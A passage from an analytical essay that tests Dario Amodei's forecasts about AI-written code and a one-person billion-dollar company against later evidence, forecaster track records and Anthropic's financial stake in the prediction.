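In March 2025, two months before he predicted the one-person company, Amodei told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would write 90 percent of code within three to six months and might write essentially all of it within twelve. Fore (2025), in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, reported the forecast as a threat to thousands of programming jobs.

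Amodei appears to have missed his first deadline, September 2025. ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* found that companies were using more AI-written code but were nowhere near 90 percent. Amodei had not said whose code he meant, so *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, by a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, considered a more charitable reading that covered only Anthropic. It concluded, seven months after the forecast, that even the narrower claim was probably not true yet.

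By March 2026, Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90 percent of code looked much better. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) revisited it after exactly a year. The writer had saved it expecting to laugh at it, but now thought that AI might well be producing 90 percent or more of new lines of code, and that Amodei was wrong only because his remarks were "too facile". If that is right, the 90 percent arrived at most about six months late.

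A similar delay would put the first one-person billion-dollar company in 2027. But that forecast is riskier than the one about AI-written code. The share of code that AI writes rises gradually as models improve and programmers adopt them, so a forecast that is a little early soon comes true. Better models don't similarly guarantee that a founder will build a billion-dollar company before hiring anyone.

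### How company leaders' forecasts have held up

Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored many forecasts against 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests correcting for this, since when they said something would take six months, it usually took six to 18.

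His rule gives a wide range for this forecast. Amodei allowed about 19 months, from May 2025 to the end of 2026. The range extends to three times that, or 57 months, which ends in early 2030. By this rule, a one-person billion-dollar company would probably appear before then, but the Metaculus forecasters thought that very unlikely by nearly the same date.

Todd's own record is a reason to be somewhat suspicious of a low number like 6 percent. He gave AI a 7 percent chance of solving a famous open mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, by December 2027. By his account, it seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. Superforecasters also underestimated business growth. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in yearly revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion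 by July.

Most of these forecasts, however, were about what AI can do or how much AI companies earn. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or the wider economy by now. The one-person company depends on both AI progress and wider economic change, because the agents have to be good enough and customers and investors have to trust a business that has no staff. Todd's correction probably works better for the agents' abilities than for that trust.

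The Metaculus odds still look too low in hindsight. Polsia had reached a quarter of the required value by June 2026, about six months after it launched and three and a half years before the question closes. But 70 to 80 percent seems too high for 2026, because the code forecast and Todd's scoring both suggest Amodei's dates tend to be early.

### What Anthropic gains from the forecast

Amodei has a larger financial interest in this forecast now than he had in 2025. *Dario Amodei has only 1 direct report, his chief of staff* (Fore, 2026) reports that Anthropic was valued at $965 billion in June 2026 and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors will pay more for those shares if they expect AI agents to do work that employees now do. A 1 percent change in that valuation is almost $10 billion, about ten times the value of the company he predicted.

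Anthropic also earns money when founders buy agents because they believe the forecast, whether or not their businesses succeed. Stripe has a similar interest in its own figures, since it charges founders to set up companies and process payments. But Carey also published the fall in median revenue and the advantage of larger founding teams, which makes the rest of the analysis more believable because neither finding helps sell Atlas to solo founders.

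Amodei could be right despite his financial interest. He risked embarrassment by naming a year. He also sees Anthropic's models before the public does, so he may well have known more than the Metaculus forecasters about how good agents would become. He has no comparable advantage in judging whether a solo founder will find enough customers or choose to keep working alone as the company grows.
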